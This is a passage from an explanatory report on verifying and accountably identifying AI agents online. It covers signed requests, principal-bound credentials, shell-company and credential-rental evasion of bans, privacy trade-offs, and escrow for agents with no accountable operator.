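One response is to make the name on a request verifiable. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft internet standard for this. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

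1. The agent's operator creates a key and publishes the matching public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request and adds a line that says where to find the public key.
3. The website it visits fetches the public key and checks the signature.

An impostor can't sign requests as Perplexity without Perplexity's secret key. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was signing its requests by August 2025. A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), adds a file in which the operator describes the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it.

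Signatures prevent impersonation much better than they prevent churn. A blocked operator can leave the signature off and pose as an ordinary browser, or buy a new domain for a few dollars and publish a new key there. The standard is most useful to a website that imposes a strict newcomer penalty by admitting only signed agents with a good record.

A signature may also identify only an intermediary. Browserbase now signs its requests, and Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Browserbase Verified* classifies it as an intermediary, meaning its customers can control what the software does. If Browserbase's requests had been recognisable this way during the dispute, Cloudflare could have separated them from Perplexity's own, but it still could not have told which ones Perplexity had ordered. Relays create the same difficulty for AI companies.

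### Tying an agent to its principal

Chan and colleagues propose going further and linking agents to people or companies who can face legal action. They compare this to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the owner without showing everyone the owner's name. Their proposal has three parts. Identity binding confirms who the person or company (the principal) is and links them to the agent. Certificates contain claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles private data. An agent ID uniquely identifies one running copy of the agent, and other parties can use it to look up the certificates and, where appropriate, the principal.

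Ramil and colleagues describe a version built on digital credentials. In outline, such a system could work as follows.

1. An issuer, such as a government or a company that checks identities, verifies the principal and gives them a signed credential.
2. The principal signs a statement authorising the agent's key to act for them, within limits such as a budget and an end date.
3. Before dealing with the agent, the other party checks both signatures, the limits, and whether the agent holds the key. It also checks a public list of withdrawn credentials.
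4. If somebody steals the agent's key, the principal withdraws the authorisation. If the credential was obtained by fraud, the issuer withdraws that.

A marketplace that bans a principal can refuse every agent the principal authorises, including new ones with new keys, only if each agent's credential shows the principal's name or a pseudonym that stays the same. An agent may also create other agents to do parts of a job, and Chan and colleagues suggest that IDs could link these to the original agent.

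Some proposals also cover the agent's software, to stop an operator from changing it while keeping the same trusted key. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding together the responsible user, the agent's code and its public identity. Ramil and colleagues propose recording a hash of the model and comparing the agent's behaviour with its past record. Every honest update also changes the hash, so operators would have to renew their records often, and other parties would have to decide which changes matter.

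A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more reason to want it.

### Shell companies and rented credentials

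A company can be a principal, and an operator can set up a new company after a ban. In the worked case, the reset cost would have to rise from $500 to about $1,054 to deter the operator of the busiest agent. If setting up a shell company adds less than about $554, requiring one won't be enough. One company can also be the principal for many agents, which spreads its cost across them, as Maleki and colleagues describe for phone numbers.

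Checking who owns and runs each company would help, just as a shared director helped investigators connect journal publishers. But these checks, like company checks on AI customers, would miss an operator who pays someone else to be the director.

People could also rent out their own credentials, and being able to authorise agents may make this easier. Someone who lends a developer account to a stranger usually has to hand over control of it. A lender could instead authorise the stranger's agent, keep the credential, and withdraw the authorisation if the stranger stopped paying. When a system is designed to let software act in a person's name, it is hard to tell whether the person chose the software or was paid to approve it.

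Anyone who rents out a credential risks a ban, as with rented developer accounts. A ban would matter to a business that runs its own agents, but much less to somebody who has no other use for the credential. Limiting the number of agents per person would reduce the damage from each rental, although some honest businesses would need thousands of agents.

### Privacy

An agent that runs errands for someone may contact their bank, doctor, employer and political party. If it shows the same ID to all of them, they could combine their records. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could also use leaked records of an ID's activity to pick out valuable targets. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the principal's name and release it only when necessary, for example in a criminal investigation, although this would make the intermediary a target too.

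*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a website admit wanted agents and limit their requests without tying any request to a particular sender. This protects users well, but a site that can't connect a sender's requests has less evidence to justify a ban. Separate pseudonyms for each service, as with personhood credentials, would let a site connect those requests. But services could not use these pseudonyms to warn each other about a principal, and any ID that allowed such warnings would also allow tracking.

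### Agents with no identifiable principal

Some agents will have nobody who can be held responsible for them. Their operators may be anonymous, live beyond the reach of any court, or have abandoned the software while it still has money to spend. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe open environments in which agents run on public infrastructure with no central authority. They count agent identity standards among the gaps that must be filled before other controls can work.

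A marketplace that doesn't want to refuse all such agents can limit what they could steal by requiring a deposit or using escrow, where a third party holds the customer's payment until someone has checked the work. Gatta and colleagues discuss a draft Ethereum standard for escrow, ERC-8183. In the worked case, no operator would gain by cheating if escrow reduced the share a cheat could keep from 70% to 50%. Escrow doesn't help when the harm falls on someone outside the deal, such as the target of a scam the agent was hired to run.

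Ordinary websites have a more basic difficulty because they also serve people and conventional software, neither of which carries an agent ID. A website has to recognise that a visitor is an agent before it can turn it away for lacking an ID. Chan and colleagues note that the usual puzzles for telling people from machines are unreliable, so an agent whose ID a site has blocked may be able to return without one.
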